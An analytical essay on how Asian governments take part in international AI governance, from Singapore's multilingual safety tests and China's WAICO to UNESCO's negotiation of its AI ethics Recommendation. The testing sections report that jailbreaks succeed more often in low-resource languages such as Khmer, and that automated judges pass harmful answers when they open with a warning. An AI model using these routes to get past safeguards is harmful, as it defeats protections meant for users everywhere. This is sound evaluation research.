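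### When governments use culture as an excuse

Another reason to be careful with the word "cultural" is that governments can use it to justify repression. A government that tracks a minority with facial recognition, or censors a chatbot, can say that its society values harmony over individual rights and that foreigners should respect this.

The dispute is older than AI. In the *Bangkok Declaration* of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind regional particularities and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. Critics, some of them Asian, saw this as a way for authoritarian governments to avoid scrutiny. Non-governmental organisations from across the region met in Bangkok the same year and declared that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate universal rights. Sen argued in *Human Rights and Asian Values*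 (1997) that Asian traditions contain plenty of support for tolerance and freedom, and that officials who found only obedience in them were quoting selectively.

Opinion polls can't settle whether a population accepts what its government does. Kiss and Rosa-García found more acceptance of AI in less democratic countries, and one explanation they consider is that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them. If so, high acceptance in such a country may partly result from the system it appears to justify.

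A position can pass the test for being cultural and still be wrong. Caste had deep roots in Indian ideas of duty, and B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste treated as untouchable and later led the drafting of India's constitution, attacked it for that reason in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936). When a government defends a practice as part of its culture, it makes sense to ask whether the people harmed by the practice agree with it and whether they could safely object. The Uyghurs whom China's authorities have tracked with AI could not safely object.

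Suspicion of appeals to culture can go too far. If every such appeal is treated as an excuse, only countries whose values are already in the text will have their values considered. Critics can also be selective. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that democracies have blacklists and widespread surveillance too, and that American courts have used contested algorithms to assess defendants. The Confucian political philosopher Joseph Chan argues that people in a good relationship shouldn't need to insist on their rights, but that they need rights to fall back on when the relationship fails. A clause on AI could follow the same pattern, leaving room for cultural differences while guarding against their use as an excuse. Governments might choose whether a person refused a loan by an algorithm takes the complaint to a court, an ombudsman or a council of elders, so long as someone independent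 of the lender hears it and can reverse the decision.

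## What Asian governments and researchers bring, and whether there is one Asian view

People who want more Asian countries in AI talks argue mostly from what people in Asia know and from the harm AI could do there, and rarely from Confucian or Buddhist ethics. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) complain that the United States, China and Europe are writing the rules while Southeast Asia, with over 700 million people, has little say. They wrote for the Brookings Institution in Washington and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that began work in 2024. They think other developing regions could learn how to fit rules to local conditions from Southeast Asia, because it has so many languages, levels of wealth and forms of government.

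Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, appeal more to the self-interest of rich countries. Criminal groups run online scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and by one estimate they took $3.5 billion from Americans in 2023. Estimating how much AI would help these groups requires knowing how they operate. Ee and Kraprayoon also point out that a prompt in a less common language can get past a model's safeguards. A criminal in any country can paste in a request in Thai, so safeguards that fail in Thai are a risk everywhere. Thailand and Vietnam were nonetheless absent from the Bletchley Park summit.

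At a forum in Singapore in December 2024, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman called discussions of AI governance narrow, because they concentrate on the United States, Europe and China, and shallow, because they stop at principles, according to a summary by Koh, Norhashim and colleagues in *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*. Officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates digital industries, write in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that researchers should consider the region's needs while they are still deciding what to study. After co-hosting a session on AI crises at the New Delhi summit, AI Safety Asia (2026) argued that testing models together builds the trust that lets regulators contact each other in an emergency.

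These advocates promise three different benefits. Asian participants might know things that other negotiators don't, put new subjects on the agenda because their priorities differ, or help Washington and Beijing agree by mediating between them. A participant could offer one of these without the others. Cambodian officials, for example, could know a great deal about scam centres and still have no influence in Washington.

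### What Singapore's tests found

Singapore has done the most to show that regional knowledge matters, through a series of tests on AI models. The first was a red-teaming challenge, in which people look for a system's faults by trying to make it fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore in November 2024 from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Each national group had already listed the three kinds of prejudice that most concerned it at home. The specialists then tried to get biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, without knowing which model was which. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would, first in English and then in their own languages.

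One Singaporean asked an AI model for a dialogue between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with "relevant names" for each. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names that match old stereotypes about each group's vices, but a reviewer in California would probably have approved the answer.

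Participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators agreed about 1,335 of them. The annotators accepted 49 percent of the flagged answers in English and 67 percent of those in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the participants' command of each language affected the result. IMDA's staff scored the English answers and annotators from each country scored the others, so some of the gap may come from differences in how strictly they scored. The challenge is evidence that these failures exist, but because participants chose which answers to flag, neither percentage measures how often the models fail in normal use.

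#### The joint test in ten languages

A second test measured the difference between languages more carefully. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An earlier summary from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, credits Singapore and Japan with leading the work. The later report names only Singapore, though Japan ran its own check of the Japanese results and a Japanese institute had written some of the questions.

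The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated all or part of the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the models. A third AI model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. Human annotators then judged the answers too, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model.

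On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85 percent of the time and the other 74 percent. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. The gap was wider for jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English did worse than other languages on privacy.

The more useful finding was that the automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15 percent of Telugu answers and 10.6 percent of Mandarin ones. In the most common case, the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. Automated judges are attractive to companies because human annotation is slow and expensive. But if a company's judge passes 90 percent of its model's Japanese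 answers, a disagreement rate of 18.9 percent means that Japanese readers might accept as few as 71 percent.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most of the tests only once, that few people annotated each language, and that some translated prompts kept English names or references that made little sense locally. The two models are also old now. The figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the advice to check an automated judge separately in each language should still hold.

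#### Whether this needed Asian governments

Some of this was known before any Asian government got involved. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University in the United States used an online tool to translate harmful requests into less common languages. By trying several languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards on 79 percent of the requests. They found this weakness without needing a native speaker, but noticing what was wrong with the prisoners' names required knowledge of Singapore.

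Cantonese falls in between, because Canada's institute supplied it. A native speaker in Canada could correct the translations into the Hong Kong dialect. But the Canadian team judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer tested anything harmful in Canada. Emigrants can supply the language more easily than they can represent people who live under local laws.

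Government participation also affected which languages the institutes tested, because they chose ones their own staff could speak. Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Hindi were missing. Cambodia was among the 14 Asian countries that Singapore invited to a new challenge in 2026, so the organisers got results in Khmer. This time the participants tried to extract secret data from simulated apps. In an example from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it immediately in reply to a simple question about whether it knew any special words. The example involves one person and one app, and the apps often answered the same prompt differently on different attempts, so the size of the gap does not deserve much weight.

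The Frontier Model Forum, a body that large AI developers set up to work on safety, cites both the 2024 challenge and the ten-language test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum advises developers to validate automated judges in each language and to have native speakers with technical expertise design and grade the tests. Companies may ignore this guidance, but it is a clear case of knowledge from Asia changing what an influential body recommends, and the change came through technical work rather than negotiation over a summit declaration.

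Taking part in a test also doesn't give a country much control over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that in three joint exercises by the safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, annotated answers in one exercise. In a later test of AI agents, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running any models. Southeast Asian advocates similarly complain that they contribute to the summits while others set the terms. In the testing exercises, though, Singapore was one of the countries setting the terms.

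### How Asian governments' priorities compare

Asian governments could also enrich the talks if their priorities include things that the usual negotiators would leave out. The table compares their positions. Frontier risk means the danger from the most advanced models, and open models are ones that anyone can download and adapt. ASEAN is the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

| | Rules at home | Frontier risk | Open models | Main international route |
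|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding rules on generative AI and on labelling its output | Official safety framework covers loss of human control | Promotes them at home and abroad | The UN, and a new organisation in Shanghai |
| India | Guidelines that rely on existing laws | Has a safety institute, but stresses access and everyday harms | Subsidises Indian models, some of them open | The AI summits, as a voice for the Global South |
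| Japan | A 2025 law without penalties | Safety institute since 2024 | Funds Japanese models, some of them open | The G7 and the OECD |
| South Korea | A law with fines, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Funds Korean models meant for open release | The AI summits and the network of safety institutes |
| Singapore | Mostly voluntary frameworks | Safety institute that leads joint tests | Publishes open testing tools and a Southeast Asian model | ASEAN, technical networks and the UN |
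| ASEAN | Voluntary guides | A new safety network for cooperation and training | Leaves the choice to members | Its own working group |

Japan and South Korea are the most informative pair because their AI laws differ even though the countries have much in common. Both are rich democracies allied with the United States, both have AI industries that trail the American and Chinese ones, and they share much of the same Confucian inheritance. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage risks in areas such as health care and hiring, whereas Japan's AI Promotion Act relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. This suggests that shared culture and interests don't determine a country's AI law. The difference may be smaller in practice than on paper, since Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose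 them for at least the first year.

Asian governments also use the word "sovereignty" for different things. Chinese officials usually mean each state's right to set its own rules without outside interference. In India and South Korea, "sovereign AI" more often means having their own models and computing power. Japan has campaigned since 2019 for data to move freely between countries that trust each other's protections, which is nearly the opposite of keeping data at home. A clause in favour of sovereignty could please most of these governments while committing them to very little.

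Asian governments' views of the UN are easier to explain by interest than by culture. China belongs to the UN but not to the G7 or the OECD, while Japan belongs to all three. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, makes a long case for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. It argues that national rules can't contain a technology that crosses borders, and it criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for making cooperation harder. At the Singapore forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing also wanted a dedicated AI fund to help developing countries pay for training and infrastructure. Many governments outside Asia would support such a fund.

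The Paris summit in 2025 produced several texts, and Asian governments split over them. In Asia Times, Seth Hays, who runs a rights consultancy in Taipei, notes that China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea all joined the main statement. India was the only Asian country to join a charter on AI in the public interest, and Japan signed the Council of Europe's treaty on the sidelines. No Asian country signed a declaration on keeping weapons under human control. Hays sees a shared preference for fixing practical problems over arguing about hypothetical ones. That fits Singapore well but China less well, since China's safety framework covers loss of control.

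#### China's new organisation

China has gone furthest in turning its priorities into an institution. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for respect for national sovereignty and for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more soon followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO's first priority is to train people and share technology with developing countries. It will also match countries that need AI systems with suppliers and support the UN's work on AI.

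China wants the UN at the centre, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended its launch and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In November 2026 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

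WAICO's membership list is better evidence about Asian unity than the speeches are. SESEC lists 37 members, including seven of the 11 ASEAN countries: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines are not on the list. Of the six Asian countries in the core group that Velasco and colleagues proposed, only China is a member. Most of the other members have limited AI capabilities, so WAICO may greatly widen access but have little effect on how companies outside China build frontier models. SESEC leaves open whether the members will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

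Joining WAICO doesn't mean taking China's side, either. On 17 November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. The seven ASEAN governments in WAICO can therefore get help from both China and Japan, which is sensible for countries that build few advanced models of their own.

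#### ASEAN's voluntary approach

ASEAN published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and has since extended it to cover generative AI. Both documents are voluntary and advise organisations on how to design and use AI responsibly. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials at IMDA in Singapore, which chairs ASEAN's working group on AI, says the guides adapt global principles such as the OECD's for Southeast Asia. So in this case the region mostly took principles that other countries had written and made them easier to use locally, which is valuable but doesn't bring a new position to the talks.

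In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed in a declaration to set up an AI safety network (ASEAN, 2025). The network is meant to pool expertise and advise the existing working group and senior officials, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* reported in January 2026 that Malaysia will host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. These are still plans, and it is too early to judge the network by its results.

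ASEAN faces a smaller version of the problem in the global talks. It usually decides by consensus, and its members range from Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, to Laos and Timor-Leste. Chua and colleagues call this diversity a "double-edged sword" for cooperation, and they recommend that members harmonise their approaches without enforcing identical rules. When they wrote, ASEAN had published a roadmap for responsible AI but had not endorsed it. In November 2026, members signed a broader pact on the digital economy, which took several years to negotiate. Singapore's deputy prime minister said it reflects how differently prepared the members are, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Some members aren't waiting for a common approach. Vietnam, for example, passed its own binding law on AI in December 2025.

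### Whether anyone has mediated between Washington and Beijing

Singapore and South Korea seem well placed to mediate between the United States and China. Both trade heavily with China, have close security ties with the United States, and are good at AI without being in a position to dominate it. But mediating takes more than good relations with both sides. Showing that either country had brokered an agreement would require a commitment that both Washington and Beijing accepted, and some reason to think they wouldn't have accepted it otherwise.

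At the Seoul summit, which South Korea hosted with the UK, China's Zhipu joined American companies in the safety pledge, though China's government signed neither official text. The pledge is an achievement, but it is hard to tell how much credit belongs to South Korea and how much to Britain. In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on military AI, where about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action". China sent a representative but didn't endorse it.

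Singapore has done more to arrange contact between countries than to broker agreement. The National University of Singapore organised the December 2024 forum with universities in Beijing and Hong Kong. One of its panels brought together the director of Singapore's safety institute, the chief technology officer of Britain's and the chief scientist of Zhipu, with a video from an official at the EU's AI Office. Chinese institutes were partners in the red-teaming challenges, and American companies supplied models. Singapore also hosted the 2025 conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities agreed by experts, not governments. Neither the United States nor China is among the participants that Vij and colleagues list for the ten-language test, Singapore's most successful joint project.

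The United States and China can also reach agreements without a mediator. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed directly that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asian mediators may be more useful at an earlier stage, when officials aren't ready to commit and scientists need somewhere to compare test results. The phone calls between regulators that AI Safety Asia hopes for would leave little public trace, so the public record could understate what Singapore and South Korea have done. For now, though, the claim that they broker agreements between governments is based more on their suitability for the role than on examples.

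South Korea has achieved more in its dealings with Europe. At the time of the Paris summit, the privacy regulators of South Korea, Australia, Britain, France and Ireland issued a joint statement on data governance and AI. The middle path that Hays describes in Asia Times is also a path between American and European attitudes to regulation. A government can easily take a middle position on regulation and still have nothing to offer in the rivalry between the United States and China.

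### One view or many

Critics can fairly question whether any of this is distinctively Asian. South Korea's approach to AI law is closer to the EU's than to Japan's. Japan has signed a human rights treaty that European governments drew up, while Indonesia has joined an organisation led by China. Flanders and Nungsari's grouping of countries also showed that Asian populations do not share one set of values. If views differ about as much within Asia as between Asia and the West, knowing that a government is Asian does little to predict what it will ask for.

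Singapore's own test gives some of the clearest evidence for this objection. In IMDA's 2024 challenge, the nine national groups each chose the three kinds of prejudice they considered most important, and no kind appeared on more than five lists. Only Malaysia and Singapore chose the same three, so there were eight different lists. Indian participants added caste, South Koreans added physical appearance, and Chinese participants gave religion a low priority.

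Asian governments do have some views in common, but governments elsewhere share them. Most Asian governments want to use AI quickly and are wary of heavy regulation, and many want more say over technology that foreign companies control. Plenty of governments in Africa and Latin America hold all three views, and the United States holds the first two.

A host who invites Singapore to a meeting to speak for Southeast Asia will hear from a wealthy, English-speaking city-state with its own AI programme. Singapore's officials try to bring their neighbours' concerns to global meetings, and the red-teaming challenges show that they take this seriously. But they are unlikely to argue for a binding law like Vietnam's, or to defend an organisation that Indonesia has joined and Singapore hasn't.

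Advocates of inclusion reply, reasonably, that knowledge doesn't have to be uniform to be useful. The failure in Khmer would matter even if every app worked in Thai. Variety strengthens the case for inviting more countries, because if all nine groups had listed the same prejudices, one group could have written the list for everyone. Chua and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they present diversity as both a strength and a difficulty.

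However, the reply supports only part of the original claim. It justifies bringing in people who know particular languages, laws and crimes, many of whom are linguists or fraud investigators who would contribute more to a testing exercise than to a summit. It does not support the idea that Asia has a distinctive approach to governing AI that the rest of the world is missing.

For some problems, though, a government's location matters more than its views. Only the authorities in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar can lawfully raid the scam centres on their territory, although researchers can study them from anywhere. An agreement against AI-assisted fraud that left out those three countries would have little effect on some of the largest operations, so their governments would need to take part even if they had nothing new to say about AI.

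## How a viewpoint gets into an agreed text

An agreement on AI-assisted fraud would need Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, but inviting them would not be enough to get their officials' knowledge into the text. Each government would have to send someone, that person would have to propose wording in time, and the other governments would have to accept it. Outsiders rarely see most of this work, but there is an unusually good record of one negotiation at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Readers can follow an African idea through the drafts and minutes, from an expert group's first version to a text that 193 countries adopted.

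### Presence, voice and influence

A government has presence in a negotiation if its delegates are in the room or on the call where the others are working on the text. It has voice if its delegates present a view early enough for the others to act on it. It has influence if the agreed text differs from the one the others would have adopted without that government.

Attendance lists show who was present, and minutes and written proposals show who expressed a view. Influence on the text is harder to establish. The best evidence is usually a phrase that is missing from one dated draft and present in the next, along with some record of who asked for it.

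Fewer countries tend to take part as the degree of involvement rises. UNESCO had 193 members in 2021, when it negotiated its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), 102 of them, about half, sent representatives to the formal meetings. Seventy countries joined the working sessions between those meetings. Only 48 members, a quarter, had commented in writing on the draft, although this was probably their best chance to be heard. Some of the governments that did not comment may have liked the draft.

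A government can also influence a text without being present. If drafters expect a powerful country to object to a phrase, they may leave it out, and the minutes will not record the omission.

### What keeps governments out, or quiet

The first obstacle at the AI summits is getting invited, and holding a summit in Asia doesn't guarantee that Asian countries will be. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country among the ten whose leaders signed a text. Indonesia and the Philippines joined it on the ministers' statement the next day. ASEAN's other seven members at the time, including Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, are on neither list.

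Governments have acknowledged that travel is another obstacle. In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), they agreed that members should help every country join international talks on AI, for instance by providing funds, with special attention to the poorest countries and small island states. Members should also make it easier for people from those countries to enter their territory for such meetings. Visas are probably a smaller problem for diplomats than for the scientists and campaigners who might advise them. In 2018 and 2019, Canada refused visas to dozens of researchers, many of them African, who planned to attend NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

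Cost and visas can't be the whole explanation, though. UNESCO held its 2021 meetings online because of the pandemic, so nobody needed a flight or a visa, but 91 members still sent no one to the formal sessions. A lack of staff or interest may matter at least as much. The working sessions took 12 days over three weeks, and the two formal sessions took five days each. The 70 countries that joined the working sessions sent 130 experts, an average of fewer than two each. A ministry with one official for all of technology policy would have struggled to follow the talks alongside its other work.

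Language barriers make it harder to get a viewpoint into the text. The first draft by UNESCO's experts was available only in English, and negotiators later spent hours on distinctions as fine as that between a right to information and access to it. A Saudi foundation supported the Arabic interpretation at the first formal session, so even in a UN agency, Arabic-speaking delegates depended partly on a donor to negotiate in their own language.

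Hosts can also exclude people by accident when they choose the dates. The New Delhi summit opened on 16 February 2026, the day before Lunar New Year, and Ramadan began later that week. Few Chinese participants came, but China was still able to endorse the declaration because governments had circulated and largely settled the text beforehand. A large country with a big embassy in the host's capital can negotiate a text without sending a delegation. A country with no embassy there would find it much harder. Chinese researchers who stayed home with their families also had no substitute for the conversations they missed.

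### Routes to influence

Hosting a summit is the broadest way to get a viewpoint into an agreed text, because the host picks the subjects as well as the guests. But few countries get to host, and a host that wants many signatures has to leave out anything its guests would refuse.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage that lasts through the rest of the talks. When negotiators decide by consensus, adding or changing a sentence takes nearly everyone's agreement, so what is already in the draft tends to stay. In the UNESCO talks, governments approved some paragraphs unchanged after arguing about them in April 2021 or reopening them in June.

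Expert groups often write these first drafts, so a seat on one can matter more than a seat in the plenary. Because experts usually speak for themselves, they are freer than diplomats to bring in ideas from philosophy or religion, but governments can later discard those ideas without offending another government.

Most governments have to rely on amendments to someone else's draft. They need people who can read a long text closely, write precise alternatives and submit them on time. Iran wanted the UNESCO text to mention a 2005 UN agreement on the internet, but it missed the deadline and the chairperson would not put the proposal up for discussion.

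Countries can share this work by speaking as a bloc. At the United Nations, the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, often negotiates as one, and the EU's members coordinate similarly. A small state gains the bargaining power of a large coalition without needing its own lawyer in every meeting. But members first have to agree among themselves, and an idea that matters to one society may be dropped at that stage, before other regions hear it. Bloc statements are therefore better at conveying regional positions than cultural perspectives.

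Finally, a government can refuse to sign. This gets attention but often comes too late to change the text. When the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement in 2025, the other countries issued it without them. Threatening to refuse works better during negotiations, but only if the other countries want that government's signature. Such threats are weaker at UNESCO because its constitution lets a simple majority adopt a recommendation. Governments there prefer consensus, but any government holding out in 2021 knew that the others could outvote it.

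### How UNESCO negotiated its Recommendation

A UNESCO recommendation is not binding and does not need ratification. UNESCO invites its members to apply the principles through their own laws and to report on what they have done. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) notes that many governments stressed during the talks that the AI recommendation was entirely voluntary. That probably made it easier to include unfamiliar ideas, since accepting one committed a government to very little.

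The members asked for the text in November 2019. These are the stages that followed:

| When | Who worked on the text | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | UNESCO's staff | Gave the experts a working paper with suggested values and principles |
| To May 2020 | 24 independent experts from all UNESCO regions | Wrote a first version in six weeks |
| June to August 2020 | The public, regional meetings and citizens' workshops | Made more than 50,000 comments |
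| August and September 2020 | The same 24 experts | Revised the text and sent it to governments |
| To December 2020 | 48 member states and two observers | Commented in writing |
| January and February 2021 | UNESCO's staff | Worked the comments into a new draft |
| April 2021 | Government delegates | Covered only a small part of the text in five days |
| Between the formal sessions | 130 experts from 70 countries | Discussed over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs |
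| June 2021 | Government delegates | Approved the text |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's General Conference | Adopted it |

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that the public consultation drew more than 800 responses to an online survey, over 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops. The 24 experts then had only about a month to revise the text, with more than 2,000 comments for each of them. They must have relied on summaries, so UNESCO's staff probably had a lot of influence over which comments the experts took into account.

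Some changes do suggest that people in poorer countries influenced the text. The May 2020 version calls for special attention to low- and middle-income countries because the debate on AI ethics has underrepresented them. By September the experts had added that these countries "have their own capacity". This small correction shifts the description from countries in need of help to countries that others have overlooked.

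The governments also had little time. They spent just over 40 hours on just over 300 amendments, or about eight minutes on each. Some paragraphs took hours, so others must have gone through almost at once. According to UNESCO's final report, the talks moved forward because many delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. The chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had also persuaded governments to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to them.

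### The path of paragraph 23

During these talks the United Kingdom asked about the source of paragraph 23, which is about people being connected to one another. UNESCO answered in its final report that Ubuntu inspired the paragraph, and quoted three African scholars on that philosophy. The report's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos, was from Namibia. The paragraph never mentions Ubuntu, so without the British question there might be no official record of the connection.

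The drafts show roughly when the idea entered the text. In early April 2020, UNESCO's staff gave the experts a working paper, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which proposed three basic values: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protecting the environment. Five weeks later the experts finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which has six. One of the new values, "living in harmony", contains the earliest form of what became paragraph 23.

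| Date | Name of the value | Central wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Not among the three proposed values | None |
| 15 May 2020 | Living in harmony | Everyone is part of "a greater whole, which is diminished when others are diminished" |
| 7 September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | The same, plus a "bond of solidarity" and a search for peaceful relations "tending towards consensus with others" |
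| 25 June 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Everyone is part of a greater whole that "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive", and relations tend "towards care for others" |
| 23 November 2021 | The same | The same |

So the idea almost certainly entered the text while the experts were writing it, between 10 April and 15 May 2020, before the public or any government had commented. The wording also supports the Ubuntu explanation. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that a person with ubuntu knows that he or she "belongs in a greater whole and is diminished when others are humiliated or diminished". The experts' sentence is so similar that coincidence is unlikely. Their chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, though that doesn't show that she proposed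 the sentence.

Some of the paragraph's ideas may have come from outside Africa. The English poet John Donne wrote in 1624 that "any man's death diminishes me". The staff's working paper had also suggested solidarity as an emerging principle and cited a Canadian declaration on AI that includes it, so the sentence about a bond of solidarity may have come from there. The working paper also makes its own cultural argument for protecting the environment. It notes that some societies don't see people as separate from nature, and gives the example of the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which a 2017 law treats as a legal person.

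#### What happened to the idea afterwards

The paragraph changed most between September 2020 and June 2021, when governments became involved. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which delegates approved on 25 June, already has the final wording. The change probably came before June, because the working sessions between the two formal meetings began at paragraph 26, and the final report does not list paragraph 23 among those unresolved in April. So either UNESCO's staff rewrote it after reading the governments' comments or delegates rewrote it in April. It isn't clear which, or who asked for the change.

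The new sentence is more cheerful and less demanding. The older one implies that harming one person harms everyone, which would be a reason to reject an AI system that benefits most people by treating a few badly. The new one also covers everyone, but a government could satisfy it by pointing to a training programme. The word "consensus" is also gone. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu and others have described decision by consensus as an important part of African political tradition, so that word may have had the clearest practical meaning in the older paragraph.

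The word "harmony" also disappeared, apparently on purpose. It and its variants occur six times in the September 2020 passage on this value, but never in the passage that governments approved. Both 2020 drafts also list the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, by Yi Zeng, a Chinese member of the expert group, among existing frameworks. When governments moved that list from the Recommendation to an annex to the final report, Zeng's principles were no longer on it. Some governments may have disliked the word because Chinese leaders have long used "harmonious society" as a slogan, but this is a guess, since the final report doesn't explain the change.

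The idea therefore survived, though someone familiar with Ubuntu might not recognise it. It entered the text through a panel of 24 people chosen for regional balance, and the 102 governments that came later made it vaguer. Anyone who wants cultural perspectives in AI agreements might do better to focus on who is on the drafting panel than on how many countries are invited to the final meeting.

### What governments won and lost

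UNESCO's final report names the countries behind some of the other proposals, most often Iran and Russia:

| Proposal or concern | From | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State that members apply the text "on a voluntary basis" | Russia | Added |
| Refer to the UN Charter | Iran | Added in two places, refused elsewhere |
| Mention the right to development | Iran and others | Governments added a reference to a 1986 UN declaration on it |
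| Protect countries from economic sanctions | Iran and a few others | Refused, but the words "including through multilateralism" went into the preamble |
| Make open data subject to national law | Russia and Iran | Refused |
| Replace the term "gender diversity" | Russia | Refused |
| Identify who should receive code or data when a system threatens human rights | Singapore | Text unchanged, concern recorded |
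| Keep open the question of legal personality for AI | Japan | Text unchanged, comment recorded |

The successful proposals required almost no concessions from the other governments, which already knew that the text was voluntary and that the UN Charter existed. Iran asked for protection from sanctions and got three words about multilateralism. Its request did influence the text, but those words don't help a country under sanctions buy chips.

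Singapore's concern was different, because acting on it could have made the text more practical. The Recommendation suggests that developers may have to share code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. Singapore pointed out that, without any indication of who should receive them, this requirement could compromise privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The other governments kept the general wording and did not name a recipient.

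This list probably misrepresents who had influence. Governments often asked for their objections to appear in the report when they lost an argument, but had no reason to ask when they got what they wanted. The report repeatedly describes proposals by Iran or Russia as "rejected by consensus", which can only mean that the country stopped insisting in exchange for a mention in the report.

#### Human rights and local custom

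Paragraph 65 addresses the danger that governments will use culture as an excuse. Under it, members should make sure that companies and others who build or use AI respect international human rights law. In doing so, members should take full account of cultural diversity, "including local customs and religious traditions", while bearing in mind that human rights are universal and take precedence.

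Iran and Russia wanted to remove the reference to the precedence of human rights. Without it, a government could have argued more easily that a local custom limits a right. Russia also wanted to delete the mention of local customs and religious traditions, which may surprise readers who expect authoritarian governments always to defend cultural exceptions. The report doesn't include Russia's reasons. The other governments thought the original wording was delicately balanced, and everyone eventually accepted it.

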